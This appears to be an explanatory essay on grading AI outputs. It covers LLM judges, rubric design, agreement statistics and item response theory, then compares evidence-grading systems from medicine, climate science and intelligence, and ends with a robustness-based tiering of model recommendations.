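To track gradual progress, hamel.dev suggests the compromise of asking several yes-or-no questions and adding up the results, as in "4 out of 5 expected facts included". HealthBench's rubrics work this way. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, a Google study of answers about metabolic health, found that yes-or-no criteria produced higher agreement than rating scales among experts, non-experts and automated graders, and that grading took about half as long.

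The compromise has drawbacks. An answer that almost meets a criterion scores the same as one that ignores it, and two answers with the same total may have failed on different points. Someone also has to know in advance what a good answer contains, which is easier when grading a list of facts than when grading how persuasive an essay is. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a partial remedy called SedarEval, which keeps separate lists of points to add and points to deduct. An evaluator can then tell a correct answer that lost points from a wrong one that earned some credit.

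Graders can also differ on single criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 2,793 yes-or-no decisions about research reports. They disagreed on 600, and Gemini was more generous in 452 of those. On average, the share of criteria a report is credited with meeting would be about 11 percentage points higher with Gemini as the judge than with Claude.

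How much a third mark lowers agreement seems to depend on what the mark means. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI agents that write research reports, adding a partial-credit mark to each criterion lowered agreement between people and LLM judges from about 0.73 to 0.55 in macro F1, which gives every class equal weight. But random guessing among equally common classes would score 0.50 with two marks and 0.33 with three, so much of the drop comes from having more ways to disagree.

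*SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, found that adding a third category barely reduced agreement between LLM judgments. Pairs of judgments agreed 94.1% of the time on whether a response satisfied a criterion, and 92.3% when they also had to separate responses that contradicted the criterion from those that merely failed to satisfy it. Whether a text contradicts a requirement is a fairly definite question, unlike whether it partially meets one, which depends on how much the grader considers enough.

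### Measuring agreement

The percentage of identical marks can be misleading. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed share of identical marks and $p_e$ the share expected if each grader handed out their usual mix of marks at random. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two graders above agreed on 85% of answers, their kappa would be only 0.17. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, and raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge.

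Plain kappa treats a 1 against a 2 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. For ordered marks, weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. With $o_{ij}$ the observed share of answers that get mark $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, and $e_{ij}$ the share expected by chance, the usual version squares the distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}.$$

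Suppose two graders mark 100 answers from 1 to 5, with these results:

| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | B gives 4 | B gives 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 1 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| A gives 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| A gives 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 13 |

The two graders give the same mark to only 40 of the 100 answers, but they differ by just one mark on the other 60. Each grader uses every mark 20 times, so chance agreement is 20% and kappa is low, at $(0.4-0.2)/0.8 = 0.25$. Weighted kappa accounts for the size of each disagreement. The average squared distance between the marks is 0.6, against 4 by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of $1 - 0.6/4 = 0.85$.

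If the same marks are converted to pass or fail, with 4 and 5 as a pass, the graders agree on 84 answers instead of 40. Kappa for the pass-or-fail version is 0.67, higher than the 0.25 for exact marks but lower than the weighted 0.85. The choice of statistic can therefore reverse a comparison between scales of different lengths. Weighted kappa also depends on its weights, and would be about 0.63 with plain instead of squared distances.

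Low agreement can come from gaps in the marking rules rather than from the scale. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares the marks from 0 to 10 that human examiners and language models gave to Thai bar exam essays. Average weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.47 between examiners and 0.71 between models, on only 15 items. Most of the gap came from three items on a point that the marking regulations did not settle. Without those items, agreement by a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

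### Consistent marks that are wrong

LLM judges vary widely in test-retest consistency, which is a grader's agreement with itself when it marks the same outputs again. On MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, nine of 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single marking, and the other three needed two markings.

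These essay judges were still wrong, some marking too strictly and others too generously. Averaging a judge's repeated marks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that reliability statistics miss such errors because they measure random variation, and a bias is the same every time. Two judges with the same bias will even agree with each other.

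Leniency matters more for tiers than for rankings. If a judge adds half a mark to every output, the order stays the same, but many outputs may move up a tier. A preference for long answers can change the order as well, because it raises only some outputs' marks. Position bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, mainly affects judges that compare two answers. A judge that marks one answer at a time on a scale avoids that form of position bias.

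### Thresholds on a hidden scale

The graded response model describes how a judge turns quality into marks. It belongs to item response theory, which test designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions, and dates from a 1969 paper by Fumiko Samejima. The model assumes that each output has a hidden quality $\theta$ and that the judge has a threshold $\beta_k$ for each mark above the lowest. The probability that the output gets at least mark $k$ is

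$$P(Y \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}.$$

An output exactly at the quality threshold for a score has a 50% chance of reaching that score. The discrimination $\alpha$ sets how sharply this chance rises with quality near the threshold. A judge with a high $\alpha$ rarely gives a 3 to an output clearly below the threshold for a 3.

On a three-point scale with $\alpha = 2$ and thresholds at −1 and 1, an output with $\theta = 0$ gets a 2 about 76% of the time, and a 1 or a 3 about 12% of the time each. A more lenient judge with thresholds at −2 and 0 would give the same output a 3 half of the time. The model also shows when a tier is too narrow. If the thresholds on either side of a tier are only 0.2 apart, an output exactly halfway between them is placed in that tier about 10% of the time.

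In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) applied the model to seven LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge marked the same outputs with four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. The model used one estimate of each output's quality across all four versions, but separate thresholds and discrimination for each version.

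The researchers set two standards. The spread of estimated quality among outputs with the same mark should vary by less than 10% across the four versions, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality should reflect differences between outputs rather than uncertainty in the estimates. On 14 criteria for summaries, conversations and other text, only 15 of the 98 combinations of judge and criterion met both standards, and none did on images. More detailed instructions usually made the judges less sensitive to wording.

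The hidden quality in this analysis comes from the judge's own marks, so a judge that consistently preferred long answers would seem to recognise quality. A judge can therefore meet both standards and still be wrong. Choi and colleagues found that the judges' marks had correlations with human ratings of between 0.2 and 0.5 on text and close to zero on images.

### Splitting a rubric into smaller questions

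If yes-or-no questions are easier to answer, breaking a rubric into them should improve grading. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this at RAND, a research organisation, on four sets of work that experts had already graded. Five older models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, served as judges with five methods:

- Single rubric: the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one mark.
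- List of items: the judge answers yes or no to each item separately, and the software adds up the answers.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits a general rubric into weighted smaller criteria.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- Prompt optimisation: software adjusts the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The table gives the average distance from the experts' marks, as a percentage of the scale's range, averaged over the five judges.

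| Method | School essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Metaprompting | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Prompt optimisation | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four sets. The list of items did better on biology, mainly because it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric, though these differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

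This is some evidence against splitting up a rubric that was written as a whole, but weaker evidence about yes-or-no marks themselves. The biology experts also gave each item a 0 or 1, so that comparison is between asking about the items separately and asking about them together.

For harmful requests, three people each judged whether a reply was harmful, and adding their votes gave a score from 0 to 3. A reference score of 1 therefore meant that one of the three judged the reply harmful. The rubric given to the judge defined a 1 as "minimal help", so a judge could follow it perfectly and still disagree with the reference.

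Even the best method had an error of 12.9% of the range on the essays, or about two thirds of a mark on the experts' 1-to-6 scale. A one-mark difference between two essays is therefore weak evidence that one is better. In a small pilot, people without expertise did no better, with errors of 15.9% on essays and 18.7% on biology.

### Marking with and without the answer

The information a judge has can matter more than the scale it uses. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells whose answers they could calculate from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems answered every question, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Judges then marked each answer right or wrong under three conditions. In the first, they saw the correct answer and how close a reply had to be.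 In the second, they saw the material that the system had retrieved. In the third, they saw only the question and the reply.

| Judge | What it saw | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy it reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | correct answer | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | question and reply only | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
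| Qwen3-14B | correct answer | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | retrieved material | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | question and reply only | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |

With the retrieved material, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected a third of the correct answers, but it accepted enough incorrect ones that the overall accuracy it reported was almost exactly right. An evaluator who checked only the average would have missed these errors. The judge was also consistent. When it marked 300 answers again without the reference, 97.3% of its verdicts stayed the same.

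The grading errors did not always cancel out. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the question and the reply, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried the database, and put that system's accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. Under the same conditions, Qwen3-14B gave first place to a system that answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

These questions are unusually hard to check because many require combining results from dozens or hundreds of papers, and a judge would do better on questions it could work out for itself. But the judges did poorly even though all of these marks were binary, the simplest possible scale. A judge that can't tell whether a figure is right is unlikely to be able to tell how far off it is. When the correct figure is available, software can calculate the difference without a grader having to choose a score.

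### Whether more tiers add information or noise

An evaluator can always turn a fine scale into a coarse one by merging marks, as in the pass-or-fail example above, so extra marks don't by themselves remove information. They do harm if they change how graders judge, or if readers take small differences seriously when those differences are mostly noise.

Choi and colleagues tested how scale length affected ratings of conversations on three criteria. Averaged over the seven judges, the share of variation in estimated quality not due to uncertainty rose from 0.80 on a three-point scale to 0.93 on a five-point scale, and stayed at 0.93 on a seven-point scale. The seven-point scale had no clear benefit over the five-point scale, and judges using it were slightly more sensitive to the wording of their instructions.

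Models' agreement with people varies less regularly with the scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models mark 150 items on three scales. They compared the average human mark with the average model mark by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two always match and lower when they differ randomly or one is consistently more lenient. The correlation was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

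The 0 to 100 scale did not come last, which suggests that more marks don't simply add noise. But graders could use fractions on all three scales, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers more than the number of tiers. The task made a much larger difference than the scale did. On the 0 to 5 scale, the correlation was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.517 for MT-Bench's open-ended conversations.

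A long scale can also have fewer distinct levels in practice than it has points. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 marked answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its marks formed only three distinct groups (1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10), so a 9 from GPT-4 did not reliably indicate a better answer than a 7.

The practical approach is to collect marks on a scale of about five points, compare a sample with expert marks, and merge neighbouring marks that the experts do not distinguish. The number of tiers then depends on the judge and the task, and where to put the boundaries is a separate decision. Starting with too many points is safer than starting with too few, because splitting a coarse mark later requires grading the outputs again.

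## Grading the evidence behind a claim

The judges in the solar-cell experiment did well only when they could see the correct answer. Many claims have no known answer yet, such as predictions of how much a new drug will prolong lives or how rainfall will change by 2050. Experts in medicine, climate science and military intelligence sort these claims into tiers by the strength of the evidence. The guidance in these fields separates this strength from the probability that a claim is true, but people who use the tiers often confuse the two. In tests so far, language models have assigned these tiers poorly.

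### Equal probabilities, unequal evidence

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A doctor who knows nothing about a new drug might also give the next patient to take it a 50% chance of improving. Thousands of flips support the estimate for the coin, while the doctor has almost no evidence for the one about the drug.

The difference matters as soon as new results arrive. Suppose that before any test, every success rate from 0% to 100% seems equally plausible. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

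$$\frac{s+1}{n+2},$$

a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the 18th century. For the untested drug, this gives 1/2. If eight of the first ten patients improve, the probability jumps to 9/12, or 75%. For a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 flips, eight heads in the next ten flips would raise it only from 50% to 50.3%.

The two predictions get the same Brier score, since a stated 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. But the difference between them matters to someone deciding what to do next, because a trial of the drug could easily be worth its cost, while more coin flips would be a waste of time.

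### Four grades of medical evidence

Medical guideline panels commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which a group of researchers began to develop in 2000. It rates how far to trust an estimate of what a treatment does. PCMedProject's *GRADE methods* lists the four grades, which amount to the following:

| Grade | How close the true effect is to the estimate |
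|---|---|
| High | very confidently, close |
| Moderate | probably close, but possibly quite different |
| Low | possibly quite different |
| Very low | probably quite different |

The starting grade depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low, as Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, explain. Raters then look for five reasons to lower the grade:

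- Risk of bias: the studies had flaws, such as assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment.
- Inconsistency: the studies found very different effects and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- Imprecision: the studies were too small to pin down the effect.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared.

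The grade can rise if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. According to *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), each factor can move the grade by one or two levels, but never below "very low".

The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) includes two examples of lowering an evidence grade. In one, good randomised trials had shown that antiviral drugs work against seasonal flu, but a panel wanted to know about bird flu. The panel judged that the viruses might respond very differently, so it lowered the evidence two levels for indirectness, from high to low. In the other, eight observational studies examined whether treating flu early with oseltamivir prevents deaths. None adjusted for differences in age, vaccination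 or existing illness, so the grade fell from low to very low.

The grade also depends on what the claim is. Guyatt and colleagues describe trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia in which the best estimate was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52 fewer. The claim that the drugs reduce deaths is not downgraded for imprecision, because the whole interval is on one side of zero. The claim that they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 is downgraded, because the true figure could be 6. If the panel sets the threshold at 5 instead, the claim keeps its grade. If an AI system said a treatment had "high-quality evidence" without stating the claim, readers couldn't tell what the grade applied to.

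A treatment usually affects several outcomes, and the evidence for each gets its own grade. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that the overall grade is usually the lowest grade among the outcomes critical to the decision. This rule is non-compensatory, so excellent evidence about pain cannot make up for poor evidence about deaths.

GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence. Schünemann and colleagues describe strong evidence that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy prolongs life by a few months, on average, for some patients with lung cancer. A panel might still recommend it only weakly, because the treatment is hard on patients and some would not think the extra months worth it. Schünemann and colleagues also say that GRADE does not remove the need for judgement and that raters can legitimately disagree. But GRADE makes them write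 down where they disagree, for instance over whether to lower the evidence rating by one level or two in the case of bird flu.

### Evidence and agreement in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has to grade claims that no trial can test. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells chapter authors to rate each finding on two scales. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high.

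The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, which guides the choice of one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both ratings, but there is no formula, and claims in the same cell can get different levels. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, a claim gets the two ratings but no confidence level.

Probability has its own scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading a confidence level as a probability. Under their guidance, authors should normally use a probability term only if their confidence is high or very high, so a reader who finds "likely" on its own can assume that good evidence supports it. "About as likely as not" means a probability of 33% to 66%, and authors should not use it to say that they don't know, as in the case of the unstudied drug.

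These rules have been hard to follow. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Groups of experts also tend to converge on a shared view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author privately write down an assessment before discussion starts. This would be just as sensible for a panel of people grading AI outputs.

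### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

American intelligence analysts use similar terms with different numbers. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets seven bands of likelihood, which the table shows beside the IPCC's.

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
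| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC climate report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a "likely" outcome may have a probability of 99%, whereas the intelligence ranges meet only at their edges. There is therefore no single correct meaning of "likely" for a model trained on both kinds of report to learn.

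Analysts may also state how confident they are in a judgement, based on the sources and reasoning behind it. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst could write that a ship will very likely sail on Friday, then say in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is moderate because it rests on one informant.

The US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) argues, based on information up to April 2019, that this separation has not worked well. The directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies wrote their own criteria. All put the quality of sources first, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior readers found the results confusing, and most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

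NIU also questions how far the two axes can be separated. It says that judging something "almost certain" with low confidence is nonsensical, because the same factors matter for both probability and confidence. That is largely right for high probabilities. By Laplace's rule, someone who starts from complete ignorance needs at least 18 successes in 18 trials to reach 95%. But knowing how often something happens in general can support an extreme probability even when there is little evidence about the case at hand. An analyst with no sources in a country can still say that a coup there tomorrow is very unlikely, because coups are rare everywhere. The axes are correlated, but an evaluator who recorded only one would lose information about the other.

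### Rating the source and the report

The Admiralty code, which NATO forces use for individual intelligence reports, splits the evidence itself in two. A letter rates the source and a number rates the information. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces NATO's definitions from 2003:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | completely reliable | 1 | confirmed by other sources |
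| B | usually reliable | 2 | probably true |
| C | fairly reliable | 3 | possibly true |
| D | not usually reliable | 4 | doubtful |
| E | unreliable | 5 | improbable |
| F | cannot be judged | 6 | cannot be judged |

When a usually reliable source reports something probably true, the rating is B2. If the same source reports something that nobody can compare with earlier knowledge, the rating is B6. An F or a 6 means that the rater has no basis for a mark, so an average that treated F as one step below E would be meaningless.

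The numbers partly measure how well a report fits what analysts already believe. A report that contradicts earlier information gets a 5 even if it is the first true account of a surprise attack. A report gets a 1 only if a different source confirms it, which is easy to misjudge when several newspapers, or several websites in a model's search results, have copied the same story.

The rules require raters to judge the source and the information independently, but they often don't. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) cites a US Army exercise in which 87% of rated reports had matching marks, such as A1, B2 or C3. Some matching is expected because reliable sources tend to send accurate reports, but 74% of the reports were rated B2, so the ratings did little to distinguish one report from another.

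Samet then asked 37 Army captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course how they read the ratings. They compared pairs of reports with different marks, estimated how often each letter appears with each number, and gave the probability that a report with a given mark was true. About a quarter of them treated the two scales as independent, while the rest expected them to be closely correlated. The rating of the information affected their estimates much more than the rating of the source. Each officer was fairly consistent from one session to the next, but different officers gave the same mark very different probabilities.

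Samet proposed replacing both marks with a single probability that the report is true. That would remove the ambiguity but hide the reason for a low number, and an analyst needs to respond differently to an unreliable informant than to an implausible story. Another option is to use separate graders, one who sees only the source's record and one who sees only the claim. This would be easy to arrange with LLM judges, which can start each task with no memory of the last.

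### Asking models to grade clinical evidence

A language model that summarises medical research could grade the evidence behind each claim. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters could do this. The study used 20,611 clinical claims from four public sources and converted their existing ratings to one scale of high, moderate, low and very low.

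Tayebi Arasteh measured both the models' internal activity and their stated grades. As each model read a claim, the study recorded its internal activity at the last token. The study trained a simple classifier on 14,425 claims to predict a claim's grade from this activity, then tested it on 3,093 new claims. Separately, the study prompted each model to rate the strength of the evidence for a claim using exactly one of the four grades. One version of the prompt had no examples, and another had eight, two for each grade.

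| Method | Correct grades, median | Rank correlation with the true grade, median |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using internal activity | 47.1% | 0.34 |
| Model's answer, no examples | 22.2% | −0.03 |
| Model's answer, eight examples | 21.8% | 0.08 |

The average gap between the classifier and the models' own answers was 25.4 percentage points without examples and 27.4 with them. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the models' stated grades were useless as a guide to the evidence.

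The classifier scored 47.1%, slightly below the 48.5% that a program would have scored by always answering "low", the grade of 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims. The rank correlation is better evidence that the classifier could tell the grades apart to some extent, since a program that always gave the same answer would not rank any claim above another.

Tayebi Arasteh excluded models that named a grade for fewer than half of the claims or gave the same grade in more than 80% of their answers. Six of the 22 models failed this test without examples, and 15 models remained in the comparison with examples. Tayebi Arasteh argues that the exclusions make the gap, if anything, too small. But a model that always answered "low" would have been excluded despite beating the classifier, so the effect of the exclusions depends on which grade the excluded models favoured.

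The study's controls cast doubt on the idea that the models internally represented how strong the evidence was but failed to express it. A classifier using only the words and letters of the claims, without a language model, separated the grades better than the internal activity did, with an AUROC of 0.789 against a median of 0.718. Adding the internal activity to the words did not improve the separation for any model. The classifier had mostly learned how claims with different grades tend to be worded, and its AUROC fell to 0.520, barely above chance, when Tayebi Arasteh trained it on two grading systems and tested it on the third.

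The grades are another problem. About 96% of the claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports. Tayebi Arasteh ranked its trials by an automatic score for risk of bias and labelled the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. GRADE rates a whole body of evidence, whereas these labels compare single trials with others in the same database. The models were given only a short claim about what a trial found, which may not mention how researchers ran the trial, so a human expert might do badly too. The classifier could learn this labelling convention from thousands of examples, but the models had eight at most.

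The study therefore gives good reason not to trust an evidence grade that a small open model assigns from the claim alone. It is weaker evidence about how well models could grade if they were given the underlying research, and it did not test closed frontier models. A fairer test would supply the trials and ask for each GRADE judgement separately, so that experts could see whether a wrong grade came from a missed bias or a misread confidence interval.

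Another result bears on whether a model represents strength of evidence separately from truth. The corpus includes 395 medical practices that seemed well supported until a randomised trial overturned them. On a set of claims in which grade and truth were unrelated, the pattern of activity that tracked grade predicted truth no better than chance. This fits with separate representations, but the high-grade and low-grade claims came from sources with different styles, so the pattern may have tracked style.

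### Climate statements and fact-checking labels

Romain Lacombe, Kerrie Wu and Eddie Dilworth ran a similar test on climate science in *ClimateX* (2023). They collected 8,094 statements from recent IPCC reports, removed the confidence levels and asked models to supply them. The best accuracy was 47%, and the models consistently overstated the confidence level of statements that the IPCC had rated low or medium. Those models are several generations old. Repeating the test with current models would require statements published after their training, because a model trained on the IPCC reports could have memorized the labels.

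Fact-checking datasets often put both axes in one list of labels. FEVER (Thorne et al., 2018) contains 185,445 claims labelled as supported, refuted or "not enough info" using Wikipedia. If the articles do not mention awards for a little-known actor, the correct label for the claim that the actor won an Oscar is "not enough info", even though a reader might be nearly sure the claim is false. The label describes the evidence in the articles and does not give the probability that the claim is true.

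A system can also choose the right label without finding the right evidence. The best early system of Thorne and colleagues labelled 50.9% of claims correctly, compared with the third that random labels would have got right. Its score fell to 31.9% when a correct verdict of supported or refuted also had to come with the right sentences. An evaluator grading the evidence behind a model's claims therefore has to check the cited passages as well as the verdict.

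AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset of real claims that fact-checkers had investigated, has separate labels for "not enough evidence" and conflicting evidence. This is close to the distinction between limited evidence and low agreement in the IPCC's grid. The separation is useful because a reader should look for more sources when evidence is lacking, but find out why the sources disagree when it conflicts. Neither label shows whether the available evidence favors the claim, so users would learn more from a model that gave both a probability and a separate evidence grade.

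### How readers understand the words

A carefully chosen tier is of little use if readers take it to mean something else. A 1951 intelligence estimate warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. In 1964, Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, described asking the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

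Some words convey probability more reliably than others. *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts did, so a warning could sound weaker to them than the analysts intended.

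Publishing a table of definitions does not solve this, because readers may never look at it. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested ODNI's seven terms on 924 people. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. When the range appeared in brackets right after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the figure rose to 66%. Neither a link to the full table nor a note that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term improved the match substantially.

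In a 2014 study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found something similar for the IPCC's terms. Readers interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the numerical range beside each term brought their estimates closer to the official meaning. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticizes an IPCC summary for policymakers that used the terms without giving any numbers.

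The improvement is large for such an easy change, but a third of interpretations in the study by Wintle and colleagues still fell outside the range printed in the text. A likely reason is that people combine the text with their own opinion of the event. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers adjust the meaning of a likelihood term to how serious the consequences would be. A model that has a precise probability could print the number alone, since a likelihood term adds a second meaning that the reader has to reconcile with the number.

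Numbers are less help with confidence levels. "Medium confidence" can't be translated into a percentage range, because it is not a probability. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried to show both likelihood and confidence, and put percentages into two of its major product lines, according to *ICs Struggle to Express*. NIU adds that letters showed the analysts' confidence in their sources, and that the agency later dropped the experiment. Mastrandrea and colleagues instead require a traceable account, which is a description in the chapter of the evidence and agreement behind each finding. An AI system could give a short version, such as "70%, based on one small trial", which shows the reader how likely the claim is and how easily the next trial could change that number.

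## Grading a recommendation that has no correct answer

People often ask language models for advice, such as whether college students should buy a laptop or a tablet. Questions like this have no answer key, and no later event will settle them. Evidence grades don't fit well either, because the best choice depends partly on what the buyer wants. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose grading a recommendation by how well it survives changes to the question. The resulting tiers are moderately related to how much people agree on a choice. But for the two most capable models in the study, the model's stated confidence predicted human agreement better than the tiers did.

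### From philosophy to a certificate

The term "warrant" comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. In 1993, Alvin Plantinga used it for the quality that, in sufficient degree, turns a true belief into knowledge. Other philosophers, including Robert Nozick and Ernest Sosa, have tied knowledge to what a person would believe in slightly different circumstances. Someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours earlier has a true belief, but looking a minute later would have given them a false one. People are hard to test this way because they remember their earlier answers, but a language model can be given each version of a question in a fresh session.

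Vardi and Sedoc define epistemic warrant as the strength and scope of a model's support for a recommendation. They measure it with a "reliance certificate", which covers only one recommendation from one model. The certificate captures only part of the philosophical idea, because it checks whether a recommendation stays the same, not whether it stays true.

The model first chooses between two options, which gives the reference recommendation. It then answers about 30 further questions, called probes, in four groups:

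| Test | What changes | Probes | Tier if this is the first test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | nothing | 10 | No Warrant |
| T1 | wording or order of options | about 4 | No Warrant |
| T2 | the context becomes narrower | 8 | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | the context becomes broader, or shifts to a related one | 8 | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tests has Strong Warrant. A single reversal (an answer that favours the other option) is enough to fail a test. The rule is non-compensatory, so a recommendation that changes when the options swap places gets No Warrant, however well it does in other contexts.

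The T1 probes swap the options, turn the question around (from "better" to "worse", for example), do both at once, or replace a word with a close synonym. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, writes the probes for T1 to T3. The certificate also records how many probes each test used and how many led to a reversal.

### Laptop or tablet for college students?

Suppose a model's first answer to this question is "laptop". The answers in the table are invented examples.

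| Test | Example probe | Illustrative answer | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | the original question, ten times | laptop each time | no |
| T1 | Tablet or laptop for college students? | laptop | no |
| T1 | Which is the worse choice for college students? | tablet | no |
| T2 | Laptop or tablet for engineering students? | laptop | no |
| T2 | Laptop or tablet for illustration students? | tablet | yes |
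| T3 | Laptop or tablet for students of any age? | tablet | yes |

Calling the tablet worse is not a reversal, because it still favours the laptop. If the other probes all favoured the laptop too, the certificate would record no reversals for T0 or T1, and reversals in one in eight probes for both T2 and T3. The recommendation would get Conditional Warrant, because T2 is the first test it fails.

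If the model had also recommended a laptop for illustration students, the T3 reversal would have made the tier Basic. Strong Warrant would also require "laptop" for students of any age. A single "tablet" among the ten repeats would have meant No Warrant.

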